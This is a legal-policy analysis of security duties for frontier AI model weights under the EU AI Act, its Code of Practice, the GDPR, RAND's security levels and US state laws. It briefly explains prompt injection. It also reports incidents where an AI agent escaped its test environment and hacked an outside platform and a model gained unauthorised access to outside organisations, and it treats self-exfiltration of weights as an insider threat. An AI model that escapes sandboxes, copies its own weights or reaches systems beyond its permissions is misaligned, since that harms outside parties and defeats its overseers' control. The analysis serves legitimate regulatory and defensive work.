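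Some weaknesses, however, have no foreseeable fix. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report on the proposed Act by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, acknowledged that methods for securing AI models had limits. It said a provider could still comply by protecting the rest of the system, since the cybersecurity requirement applied to the system as a whole. But for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies, it said compliance "may not be feasible".

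In December 2025, the UK's NCSC reached a similar conclusion about prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI system that reads the text follows them as if they came from its owner. The NCSC warned that developers may never be able to prevent this completely, and that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

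For example, a company might give an AI assistant access to incoming email and to the payroll. No filter reliably catches every instruction hidden in an email, but the company can remove the assistant's access to the payroll or make a person confirm each payment. These are the kind of system-level protections the Joint Research Centre had in mind. If the assistant exists only to act on strangers' emails without supervision, such protections would defeat its purpose, and the company has to decide whether to run it at all.

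The laws differ on what follows:

- Under the GDPR, the best available measure is not always enough, because the supervisory authority can ban processing whose risk stays high.
- Under the AI Act, a provider that cannot make the residual risk of a high-risk system acceptable may not put the system on the market once the high-risk duties apply.
- Under NIS2, stopping the activity is rarely a solution, because the directive exists to keep services such as water and electricity running. A utility can still disconnect its pumps from the internet and operate them by hand.

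Article 32 requires protection appropriate to the risk, so an organisation that cannot improve the protection can still reduce the risk by limiting the activity. But Article 32 also tolerates some risk, and almost everything online would be unlawful if an unstoppable attack were enough to forbid it. This is a sound argument against limiting activities that carry ordinary risks. It is much less convincing when the harm would be severe and permanent and the organisation could achieve most of its aim with less exposure. The company with a million DNA profiles, for instance, could keep most of them offline.

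More recent documents move in the same direction. ENISA expects organisations to consider whether old systems are worth the risk and upkeep or should be replaced or retired, though it does not regard such systems as automatically indefensible. The EU's Code of Practice goes further for the most capable AI models, allowing providers that follow it to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable.

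### Whether the duty can fall

Article 32 allows the duty to become less demanding. A clinic that deletes its old patient files has less to protect and may need less protection. Particular measures can also stop being expected, as monthly password changes have.

The state of the art can even go backwards. If the experts had chosen HAWK as the best signature method in June 2026, they would have had to return to an older one in July. A defence can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its quality. Many of the strongest AI tools for finding flaws come from companies outside Europe that decide who may use them, and the Commission is preparing for the possibility that a provider or a foreign government withdraws access. A bank that lost its scanning tool this way could not have a duty to keep using it, but it would have to look for the next best one.

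AI may eventually make software safer. If developers use it to remove most flaws before release, attackers will have fewer to exploit and slow patching will matter less. Secorvo considers it too early to tell whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Computer Weekly quotes Whitehouse as expecting a "forced correction", in which the industry has to repair the flaws it has neglected for years. That would mean a lot of patching at first and perhaps less afterwards.

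In practice the duty rises more easily than it falls. Once a company has bought a security measure, running it usually costs little, so the company can seldom cite cost as a reason to switch it off. Prices also tend to drop as more people buy, which extends the duty to smaller organisations that could once have refused because of the price. And an authority that relaxes its advice takes the blame if a breach follows.

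## Applying the clause to frontier model weights today

In the EU, the main legal protection against theft of frontier model weights is Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, which requires "adequate" cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 15 matters much less because it covers only high-risk systems such as recruitment software, does not apply yet, and mainly addresses manipulation of a system. Even when a recruitment tool runs on a frontier model, the weights usually stay on the model developer's servers, where the toolmaker cannot protect them.

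The GDPR might apply too. In December 2024 the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data may still contain some of it, in which case Article 32 would cover the weights. But Article 32 would mainly protect the people in the training data, while most of the harm from a stolen frontier model would probably fall on others.

In practice, the meaning of "adequate" depends mostly on the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Georgetown University research centre CSET called the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

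### Who has signed the Code

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Some signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety and security chapter does not affect them yet.

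The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. However, the chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory can still be in breach.

A company that hasn't signed the Code has to show compliance by other means. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he has seen how the AI Office works, but he has an interest in making its demands sound serious. If he is right, the Code is becoming the benchmark even for companies that rejected it. The CNIL's non-binding recommendations became a benchmark for the French health website in the same way.

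### Commitment 6, step by step

Commitment 6 of the chapter covers theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. It repeats "adequate" from Article 55 and adds the purpose of keeping the systemic risk from these events acceptable. The commitment lasts until the weights are public or the developer has securely deleted them. A retired model's weights on a backup drive therefore still need protection, unless the exemption for weaker models applies.

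The developer starts by writing a Security Goal, a statement of which attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover outside criminals of a defined strength, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. Insiders include the AI model itself, which might copy its own weights out of the company. The developer must also consider what its models can do now and will probably be able to do soon, since a more capable model is worth more to a thief.

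Next, the developer chooses measures that meet the goal. Appendix 4 lists the minimum, in five parts:

| Part of Appendix 4 | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| General security | Multifactor authentication, email filtering, rules for portable drives, regular updates |
| Copies of the weights | A register of every copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, encryption with at least 256-bit security |
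| Software that can reach the weights | Access only for approved people and programs, with a check at least every six months; limits on output |
| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes that isolate models from other systems |
| Proof that the security works | Outside reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for reporting flaws, a team that responds to alerts |

Limits on output are more useful for weights than for most other secrets because the file is so large. The two-terabyte model from the first section would take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer capped the connection at ten megabits per second, copying it would take more than 18 days, which would give the security team time to notice.

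Only the encryption strength and the six-month check are specified with precise numbers. Most of the other measures are described with words like "strong", "regular" or "frequent", so what they require depends on the technology and threats of the time. As the online pharmacy example showed, "regular" software updates may mean every two weeks in one year and every two days in another.

A developer may replace any listed measure with a substitute that achieves the same objective. For example, one objective is to keep unauthorised people away from the weights while the model is running. The listed measure is confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even from the machine's administrators. A developer whose older chips lack this feature could isolate those machines more strictly instead, but it would have to explain why that works equally well. Allowing substitutes avoids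 the main problem with the old Italian and Polish lists, but the developer judges its own substitute first, and the AI Office may not look at it for months.

The developer can also introduce the measures in stages as the model becomes more capable. For example, it does not need to post guards at the data centre while the model is only partly trained and can barely write a sentence.

### Where the state of the art comes in

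Measure 6.2 requires "appropriate" security measures. According to recital (a) of the chapter, a measure must often reach "at least the state of the art" to count as appropriate. The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront, beyond what the leading developers already accept as best practice.

The phrase has more force in Measure 1.3 of the same chapter, which requires signatories to keep their Safety and Security Framework "at least state-of-the-art". Every signatory must have this framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risk and which security measures it will need at each level of risk. A developer could therefore meet Measure 6.2 with a well-established security measure and still have to revise a framework that has fallen behind the best thinking on the subject.

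A signatory to the Code has therefore accepted a state of the art clause for security that Article 55(1)(d) does not contain. But the Code cannot change the Act, so a court could find a developer's protection "adequate" even if it fell short of the state of the art. The Code would be evidence against the developer but would not decide the case.

### Reporting and updating

Before it places a model on the market, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report. Its security part contains:

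- the Security Goal
- every security measure in use
- an explanation of how the measures meet the goal, including how far they match international standards or guidance such as RAND's report on securing model weights
- a justification for each substitute

The developer must also include any available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The public may see only a summary, since a complete description of the defences would help attackers.

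These reports could eventually solve the problem, present in most of the earlier cases, of how an authority finds out what comparable organisations do. The AI Office will have descriptions of several leading developers' defences and can compare them, whereas UODO had no such descriptions for Polish online shops in 2018.

The Code also sets a timetable for review, which Article 32 of the GDPR does not. Under Measure 1.3, a developer must assess its framework at least every 12 months once the model is on the market, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Such grounds include security measures that "have become or are likely to become materially less effective", as happens when attacks improve, and a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. A theft at one company can therefore oblige its competitors to reassess their own frameworks.

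Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. The developer must also send an update every six months for its most capable models, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. If a model stays the same for nine months while attackers learn to defeat the developer's monitoring software, the general rule should still require a new report, but the developer has to notice the problem without a six-month deadline to prompt it.

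If somebody steals the weights, or the model copies itself out of the developer's systems, the developer must report it to the AI Office within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

### Ten professionals with a million euros

The Code defines the outside criminals in the Security Goal as a group "roughly comparable to ten experienced, professional individuals in cybersecurity" that spends several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group has major attack infrastructure of its own but no access to the company at the start.

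The definition fixes the number of attackers, their time and their budget, but not their techniques. If AI lets the same group carry out a stronger attack on the same budget, a developer that promised to stop that group has to improve its defences to keep the promise.

A made-up budget of €1 million shows how large the effect could be. Ten people working 160 hours a month for six months provide 9,600 hours of work. If each costs €8,000 a month, their pay comes to €480,000, which leaves €520,000. Suppose the group spends the rest on AI agents, and that agent work equivalent to one hour of a professional's time costs €20.

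| Cost of AI work equal to one professional hour | Human hours | AI hours | Total compared with ten people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful AI | 9,600 | 0 | 1 |
| €20 | 9,600 | 26,000 | 3.7 times |
| €10 | 9,600 | 52,000 | 6.4 times |

The real effect could be smaller, because more hours don't help if the group is stuck on one difficult step. It could also be larger if the AI finds flaws that none of the ten would have found.

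However, a developer could argue that a group which does the work of 37 professionals is no longer "comparable to ten" and so falls outside the minimum. On this reading, AI lets more criminals reach the defined strength but does not raise that strength.

The first reading is better because experienced professionals use the tools of their time. The chapter should also be interpreted in a way that keeps it effective as AI develops, and a level of attack fixed as of July 2025 would soon stop being useful. Even if the second reading were right, the Security Goal must include other attackers the developer expects, and by now every frontier developer should expect criminals with AI agents.

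The duty rises by itself here, more clearly than under Article 32, because no one has to rewrite guidance or weigh cost against risk first. Appendix 4 is only a minimum, and the developer must do whatever else the goal requires.

The definition lacks a way to measure the rise. The most convincing test would be to hire ten good penetration testers every year, give them several months, €1 million and the best tools then available, and see whether they reach the weights. If they fail in 2026 and succeed in 2027 against the same defences, the developer no longer meets its goal. The Code calls for frequent simulated attacks "as appropriate", but does not require them to match the defined group's budget. A two-week test costing €50,000 would be little evidence that the defences could stop a group with €1 million.

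The definition also leaves out foreign governments, which have far more than €1 million and good reasons to steal a frontier model. A developer would have to include them as "other expected threat actors". A leading American or European developer could hardly leave them out honestly, but the Code lets the developer decide which governments to expect and how strong to assume they are.

### The exemption for weaker models

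However, Commitment 6 exempts a model if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

Suppose a developer releases a model through its own servers in January, and a competitor publishes the weights of a better one in October. From October, Commitment 6 no longer requires the developer to protect the January model, however much attacks have improved. If public models always stayed nine months behind the best private ones, developers would have to protect each private model for about nine months.

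The reasoning is sound, though limited. A criminal who can download a better model for free gains little by stealing a worse one, and money spent on guarding the old model would do more good elsewhere. The exemption thus fits the principle that protection should match the risk. It also means that the duty under the Code rises over time for the newest models but ends for older ones.

One problem is that the Code does not explain how to compare models that are good at different things. A public model might be better at mathematics and programming but worse at biology, and a terrorist might want the developer's model for its biology. Given the purpose of the commitment, the public model should have to be better in every area that creates a systemic risk, but a developer that wanted to save money could point to an average score.

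The Code also doesn't specify who must have made the public weights available. If thieves stole the best model in the world and posted it online, its developer's competitors could claim that all their weaker models had become exempt, and a court could rule either way. Exempting them would seem perverse, because one company's failure would free the others from their duty. But the reasoning behind the exemption applies just as well to leaked weights, since a criminal can use public weights whether the developer or a thief posted them.

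Someone who steals a model's weights can study how the model refuses dangerous requests and look for ways around those refusals that also work on the developer's newer models. An exempt model may therefore still deserve some protection, particularly if its successor shares much of its design. Article 55 contains no such exemption, so a developer that leaves an older model unguarded is relying on the Code's view of what is adequate.

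### RAND's five security levels

The report that the Code mentions is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It defines five security levels by the attackers that each should probably be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
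| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state's hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The Code's definition of criminals matches RAND's description of its third group almost word for word, with euros in place of dollars. Most of RAND's main recommendations, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access, also appear in Appendix 4. The minimum Security Goal is therefore roughly SL3, although the Code does not specify a level.

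In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to reach and expected companies to need help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a group of specialists, has since worked on a standard for that level. Much of SL5 would belong to the state of science and technology under German law's definitions, because nobody can buy all the necessary parts yet. Some of it might already be state of the art under the Code's glossary, which counts research.

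### What the developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published policies on weight security, but they describe it in different terms.

Anthropic began applying its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It reported more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The standard resembles RAND's SL3 in targeting most non-state attackers, but it excludes sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. SL3 and the Code's Security Goal both include insiders. A company using this standard would therefore have to promise the AI Office more than the standard requires.

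In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It cited RAND's finding on SL5 to explain why a single company cannot promise the highest level of security. This explanation describes the technical problem honestly, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, which was dropping some of its earlier commitments.

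OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires "High" security controls for models with high capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The controls include layered defences, restricted access and regular outside audits. The framework does not specify which RAND level these controls correspond to. Biological risks first triggered the standard, and cybersecurity risks did so in February 2026, when OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with high cybersecurity capability.

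Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations are for the whole field, and Google may well do more. But SL2 is meant to stop one professional with $10,000, and Google has signed a Code whose minimum is stopping ten professionals with €1 million. Google should therefore set a higher target in its Model Reports than the lowest level in its framework.

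Outsiders can't tell from any of these documents whether the security works. The documents still matter legally, because a regulator can hold a company to its own published target, as the UK's ICO did with Capita. This gives developers a reason to describe their security vaguely. For example, it is harder to hold OpenAI to "High" than to hold Google to its numbers.

The documents also give some evidence of best practice in the Code's sense. As written, they agree on restricting access and layering defences but differ on which attackers to stop. An expert arguing in 2026 that SL4 was already best practice would have little to cite.

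### American laws and the White House accord

The American laws mostly measure a developer against its own plan.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. They must also describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but the law does not refer to the state of the art.

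The developer must then follow its framework and can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. A developer that falls short of a demanding framework can therefore break the law even if its security is better than that of a competitor that fully meets a modest one. Publication reduces this problem somewhat, because customers and journalists can compare the frameworks. But they can learn little from a general description of weight security, and the law lets developers leave out details that would help an attacker.

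SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government copied a model and used it quietly, the developer might not have to report it in California, while the EU's Code would require a report within five days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 contained an open security standard of care, similar to Article 32 of the GDPR. It called for reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access, including by sophisticated actors. Later amendments moved away from that standard and made the act much closer to California's. Like California's, it now relies on a published framework, and it allows 72 hours to report critical safety incidents.

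Illinois's SB 315 follows the same general approach but requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor can discover that a company ignores its own plan, but has less basis for objecting that the plan is too weak, because the law is built around the company's own framework. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that SB 315 also mentions the development of a model as a trigger, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws depend on deployment.

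The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until then, auditors have no common standard for weight security, and the obvious substitute is again each company's own plan.

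A developer that operates in both the EU and the United States will probably write one security plan for both. If so, the Code sets the minimum, because it is the only one of these texts that describes an attacker the developer has to stop. The American laws make the plan harder to ignore, because a promise the developer makes for the EU and repeats in its Californian framework becomes enforceable in California.

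### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may be especially useful for weight security because a developer's own engineers are often the only people who know that a documented protection is not actually in place.

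On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that the questions were mainly about how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing the model. She also mentioned protecting physical infrastructure. This is the best evidence so far that the Commission treats theft of weights as a central concern of Article 55.

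Virkkunen did not name the companies, and not every provider received the security questions. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

By October the AI Office had also turned to two incidents from the summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

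As far as the reports show, nobody stole weights in these incidents. The incidents are still relevant to weight security, because the sandbox that should stop a model from attacking other companies should also stop it from copying its own weights out. A developer whose model can get out of a test environment will find it hard to argue that its protection against self-copying is adequate.

No fine or order over weight security appears to have become public by early December 2026. That isn't surprising after four months of enforcement, since even the first Morele.net fine took longer. The AI Office is also small for the task. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

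### Models that nobody has released

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the two summer incidents. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the question is whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The answer matters at least as much for weight theft, because a developer's newest and most valuable weights often belong to a model it hasn't released.

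The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Huxiu argues that this leaves a structural gap. On this view, a developer could finish training a dangerous model in March, leave it badly protected until its release in September, and owe nothing under Article 55 for those six months.

There are good arguments against such a narrow reading. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold for systemic risk or the provider learns that it will. That can happen during training, and early notification would make less sense if every other duty began only at release. The Act's recitals also state that providers should manage systemic risk over the model's entire lifecycle. The Code follows them and expressly includes development before a model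 reaches the market.

For a model that the developer intends to sell in the EU, the broader reading is more convincing. Adequate protection that starts on the day of release would come too late if a thief had already copied the weights. It would be odd for the Act to require protection for the original weights but not during the months before release, when theft was most likely.

A model that the developer uses only internally is a harder case. Under recital 97, internal use can count as placing on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that writes code for the developer's commercial products might qualify, but one that only helps researchers in California design the next model probably would not. The AI Office would then have little basis in Article 55 to ask how well the company protects it.

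## Drafting a weight-security clause for a law or treaty

The GDPR protects personal data, and the AI Act leaves most of the detail on protecting model weights to a voluntary code. A new clause for weights can settle more in the text itself. The drafter has to decide what to measure the protection against, whether cost counts, who declares the current standard and how often they revise it. The drafter also has to decide whether to require fixed minimum measures, and what a developer must do when no available defence is good enough.

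### The reference point

In most industries, common practice is the easiest reference point to prove, because a court can ask what hundreds of comparable firms do. Only a handful of firms hold frontier weights, so a clause based on common practice would let the firms it binds set their own standard. If three out of five developers let 400 employees reach the weights, that would be common practice, even if each company could run with only 50 having access.

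Their published promises give some reason for concern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that would introduce strong protection for its weights only "if and when" it saw evidence that its models were proficient at certain dangerous tasks. This would make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states, but the developer gave no date. The evaluation gave the developer a zero for measurable security thresholds. With so few firms to compare, one weak policy can noticeably lower the average.

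A "best on the market" standard works well for sign-in keys, which vendors sell to millions of people. It works less well for protections that only weights need. A vendor might have ten possible customers, so a useful device may be missing from the market because nobody expected to sell enough of them. A clause could deal with this by also counting measures that a developer could reasonably build or commission.

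A clause based on the research frontier would bring in such devices sooner, but also untested ones, which may fail as quickly as the encryption method SIKE did.

The drafter can instead name a class of attacker and leave the choice of measures open, as the EU's Code of Practice does in part. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the Code's duty as ongoing and based on foreseeable threats. Such a duty becomes more demanding as attackers get better tools, but somebody has to test whether the protection would stop them, and that testing is expensive.

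The drafter also has to decide which attackers the clause should protect against. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls security against superpowers implausible and proposes defending against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. That aim is realistic, but a clause limited to it would not require any specific protection against foreign intelligence services.

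A named attacker is probably the best main reference point for weights, because it depends least on what a few firms do, sell or publish. The best proven measures are still useful as evidence of what the developer could have done.

### Whether cost counts

A clause that ignores cost sets no limit on the security it requires, since a developer can always hire another guard. But letting the developer weigh cost freely would lead to too little security, because the developer has little reason to count the harm to other people.

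The European Union's industrial emissions directive, as amended in 2024, allows limited exceptions. An authority may accept weaker limits for a plant if meeting the normal ones would cost disproportionately more than the environmental benefit. The high cost must result from the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics, so a shortage of money is not enough. The authority must write down its reasons and reassess the exception at least every four years.

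Under a similar rule for weights, a developer whose older data centre cannot take a new kind of security hardware might get a one-year exception if it keeps its most capable models elsewhere. A start-up that could not afford the protection would get no exception and would have to store its weights with a company that could protect them, or train a less dangerous model. This favours rich firms, which is a real disadvantage, but a thief gets the same capabilities from stolen weights however much money the developer has.

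### Who declares the standard

If the clause does not say who sets the standard, a court decides what the standard was, but only after the weights have been stolen. Developers could set it themselves through an industry code. They know their systems best, but they would also have to pay for any measures the code required. A minister or agency is more independent and can still act quickly. Schmitz notes that some countries, including France, let ministers set security rules by order, which avoids a lengthy legislative process.

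*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies sort AI models into hazard levels and set the safeguards for each level. The levels would be similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The agencies would have six months to publish the first version.

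Intelligence agencies know more about state hackers than any standards committee does, but they have a conflict of interest. An agency that uses an undisclosed software flaw to spy on other countries has a reason not to warn developers about it. Intelligence agencies should therefore advise, and an authority that does no spying should make the final decision.

Whoever declares the standard has to learn about defences that developers keep secret. Outside experts cannot cite a monitoring system they don't know about, and publishing the details would help thieves. Under the emissions directive's procedure for confidential business information, companies share the information with the Commission and with officials who have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and most other participants see only an anonymised version.

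Anonymity is possible in an industry with many similar plants, but with five AI developers, a detail such as "this company designs its own chips" could identify the source. It would be better to publish the security objectives and the attacker named in the clause, and to send the detailed measures to each developer in a confidential annex. Developers would then know what the law expects of them, which largely answers the objection that open duties are too vague. However, the public could not check whether the annex was demanding enough, and attackers would have a reason to steal it.

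### How often to revise it

The EU's reference documents on best available techniques for industry are a working model of scheduled revision. The process has five steps:

1. The Commission organises an exchange of information between member states, industry, environmental and health groups and the European Chemicals Agency. This may take up to four years for each document.
2. A forum of member states, industry and environmental groups gives its opinion on the draft, within six months of the technical working group's final meeting.
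3. The Commission adopts the conclusions and publishes them.
4. Within four years of publication, the national authority must reconsider the permits of the plants whose main activity the conclusions cover, update them if necessary and ensure that the plants comply.
5. The Commission reviews the document again, aiming for a cycle of eight years.

The fourth step is the most valuable one to copy because it sets a deadline for every plant to meet a new standard. Article 32 of the GDPR sets no such deadline. The authority must also set the strictest limits that the plant can achieve with the listed techniques. If no conclusions cover an activity, the authority determines the best available techniques itself, so the duty still applies.

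This pace would be far too slow for protecting model weights. If a new filter is shown to work in January 2027, just after the Commission has published its conclusions, the next edition may not appear until 2035, and existing plants would then have until 2039 to comply. The Commission will evaluate the system as a whole only every five years, starting in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *Industrial Emissions Directive*, a summary of the 2024 amendment.

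A clause for weights could keep the same steps but allow one year between editions and 90 days to comply. The longest delay would then be about 15 months instead of 12 years. Attackers need only days to exploit a new flaw, so the authority also needs a way to act between editions. The directive provides one by requiring authorities to reconsider a permit when operational safety requires other techniques.

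Deadlines also fail when governments extend them. As Kokott describes, a judge ordered the seizure of the steelworks in Taranto in 2012, but the Italian government declared the plant to be of strategic national importance and let it keep operating. The deadline for completing the environmental measures moved from August 2016 to June 2017 and then to September 2017. That month, a new decree gave the operator until August 2023 for certain clean-up work. In June 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow repeated extensions when a plant seriously endangers health or the environment, and that such a plant must stop operating.

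A government could easily call its leading AI developer strategically important too, so the clause should limit how often and for how long an authority can extend a deadline. The directive does this for crises such as energy shortages, when an authority can relax the limits for three months and then for at most three more.

### A fixed minimum

With a short list of compulsory measures, developers know what is required and inspectors can check compliance from the first day. The requirements also stay the same if common practice gets worse. But they can become outdated, as the old Polish password rules did.

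The wording of the minimum matters a great deal, because a fixed cap on bandwidth can lose most of its value without anyone breaking it. Suppose the clause requires the cap of ten megabits per second from the earlier example, under which copying a two-terabyte model takes more than 18 days. A thief inside the system might first compress each weight from 16 bits to four, at some loss of quality. The file would then be half a terabyte, and copying it would take less than five days.

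A clause could instead require that copying a usable version of the model take at least 30 days. As compression improved, the developer would have to lower its cap on outbound data to comply. Some organisational rules also go out of date slowly, such as keeping a register of every copy and requiring two people to approve any transfer.

The text should make clear that a developer that has taken every measure on the minimum list must do more if the named attacker could still reach the weights. The emissions directive has a similar rule for air and water quality. If the best available techniques would not be enough to meet a legal quality standard, the permit must include additional measures.

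### When no available defence is enough

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes securing weights against top-tier adversaries as one of the hardest problems in AI security. It discusses hardware that would keep the weights locked inside and make theft substantially harder, but says this is not a complete solution. A drafter should therefore expect some developers to face attackers they cannot stop.

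The mildest option is to accept the remaining risk once the developer has used every available measure. This is reasonable for repairable harm, but not for stolen weights. The clause can also require less exposure, for example by limiting the number of copies and sites or by keeping unused models offline. The developer has to stop running the model, or not train it, only if these limits still leave too much risk.

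A stop rule should apply when the developer cannot stop the named attacker. Under the emissions directive, a plant must suspend operations if a breach of its permit poses an immediate danger to health, but this rule does not stop a plant that obeys an inadequate permit. If a weight-security clause copied this wording, a developer that followed outdated guidance could keep its weights online even after it was widely known that the guidance no longer worked.

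A stop rule that required protection against the most capable states might ban every frontier model for years, because nobody can yet promise to keep those states out. A legislator who wants such a ban should write it explicitly as one. Otherwise the clause can tie the required protection to what the model can do. A model that writes good software might need protection only against criminals, while a developer would need protection against states before training a model likely to be able to design a pandemic virus. The rule has to apply before training because the weights can be stolen as soon as they exist.

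### What treaty proposals include

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of published proposals, finds that many of them recommend information security requirements for developers above a certain threshold. It also recommends security audits and cites American nuclear plants as a precedent. Auditors would need a standard to audit against, so a drafter who requires audits must still make the other choices.

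Treaties create another reason to secure weights. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that monitoring how people use a model requires monitoring every computer that runs it. One promising approach is to keep the weights in a few data centres. Other countries would need to verify that security there was extremely strong, including against insiders. RAND found that protection against the most capable states could take many years, so Scher and Thiergart want work on it to begin early.

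The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. None of them requires the parties to secure model weights. Only the treaty's own technical body must maintain "robust security practices". It would need them because it could demand copies of the larger models that countries trained under its supervision. An appendix on immediate steps recommends better security for AI projects.

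The draft does limit what a thief could do with stolen weights. Any group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. But 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which can hold a model with one trillion weights only if the weights are compressed from two bytes each to one, a common practice. The thief could therefore run one copy on unmonitored equipment that cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit would prevent large-scale use, but a single copy could be enough to plan an attack.

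Scher and colleagues do use moving standards for other matters. The head of the technical body could immediately change the limits on training, research and unmonitored chips if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. The parties would also hold a review conference every three years. If inspectors could not verify what AI hardware was doing, its operators would have to switch it off.

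A weight-security article could adopt the 30-day rule and the switch-off rule with few changes. None of the proposals discussed here appears to contain a legal standard for weight security that changes over time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's aim comes closest, because terrorists' abilities change, but they offer it as a policy goal, not as treaty text.

### Due diligence between states

A treaty can require more over time even without a state of the art clause. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) considered what a state must do when it sponsors a company that mines the deep seabed. In its non-binding advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*, the Chamber held that the state must exercise due diligence to ensure that the company follows the rules, but does not have to guarantee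 that no harm occurs.

The judges called due diligence "a variable concept". Measures that were once sufficient may become inadequate in light of new scientific or technological knowledge, and riskier activities require more care. The judges also interpreted an older set of mining regulations in light of a newer, stricter set. The older set referred only to the "best technology" available to the contractor, while the newer one required "best environmental practices".

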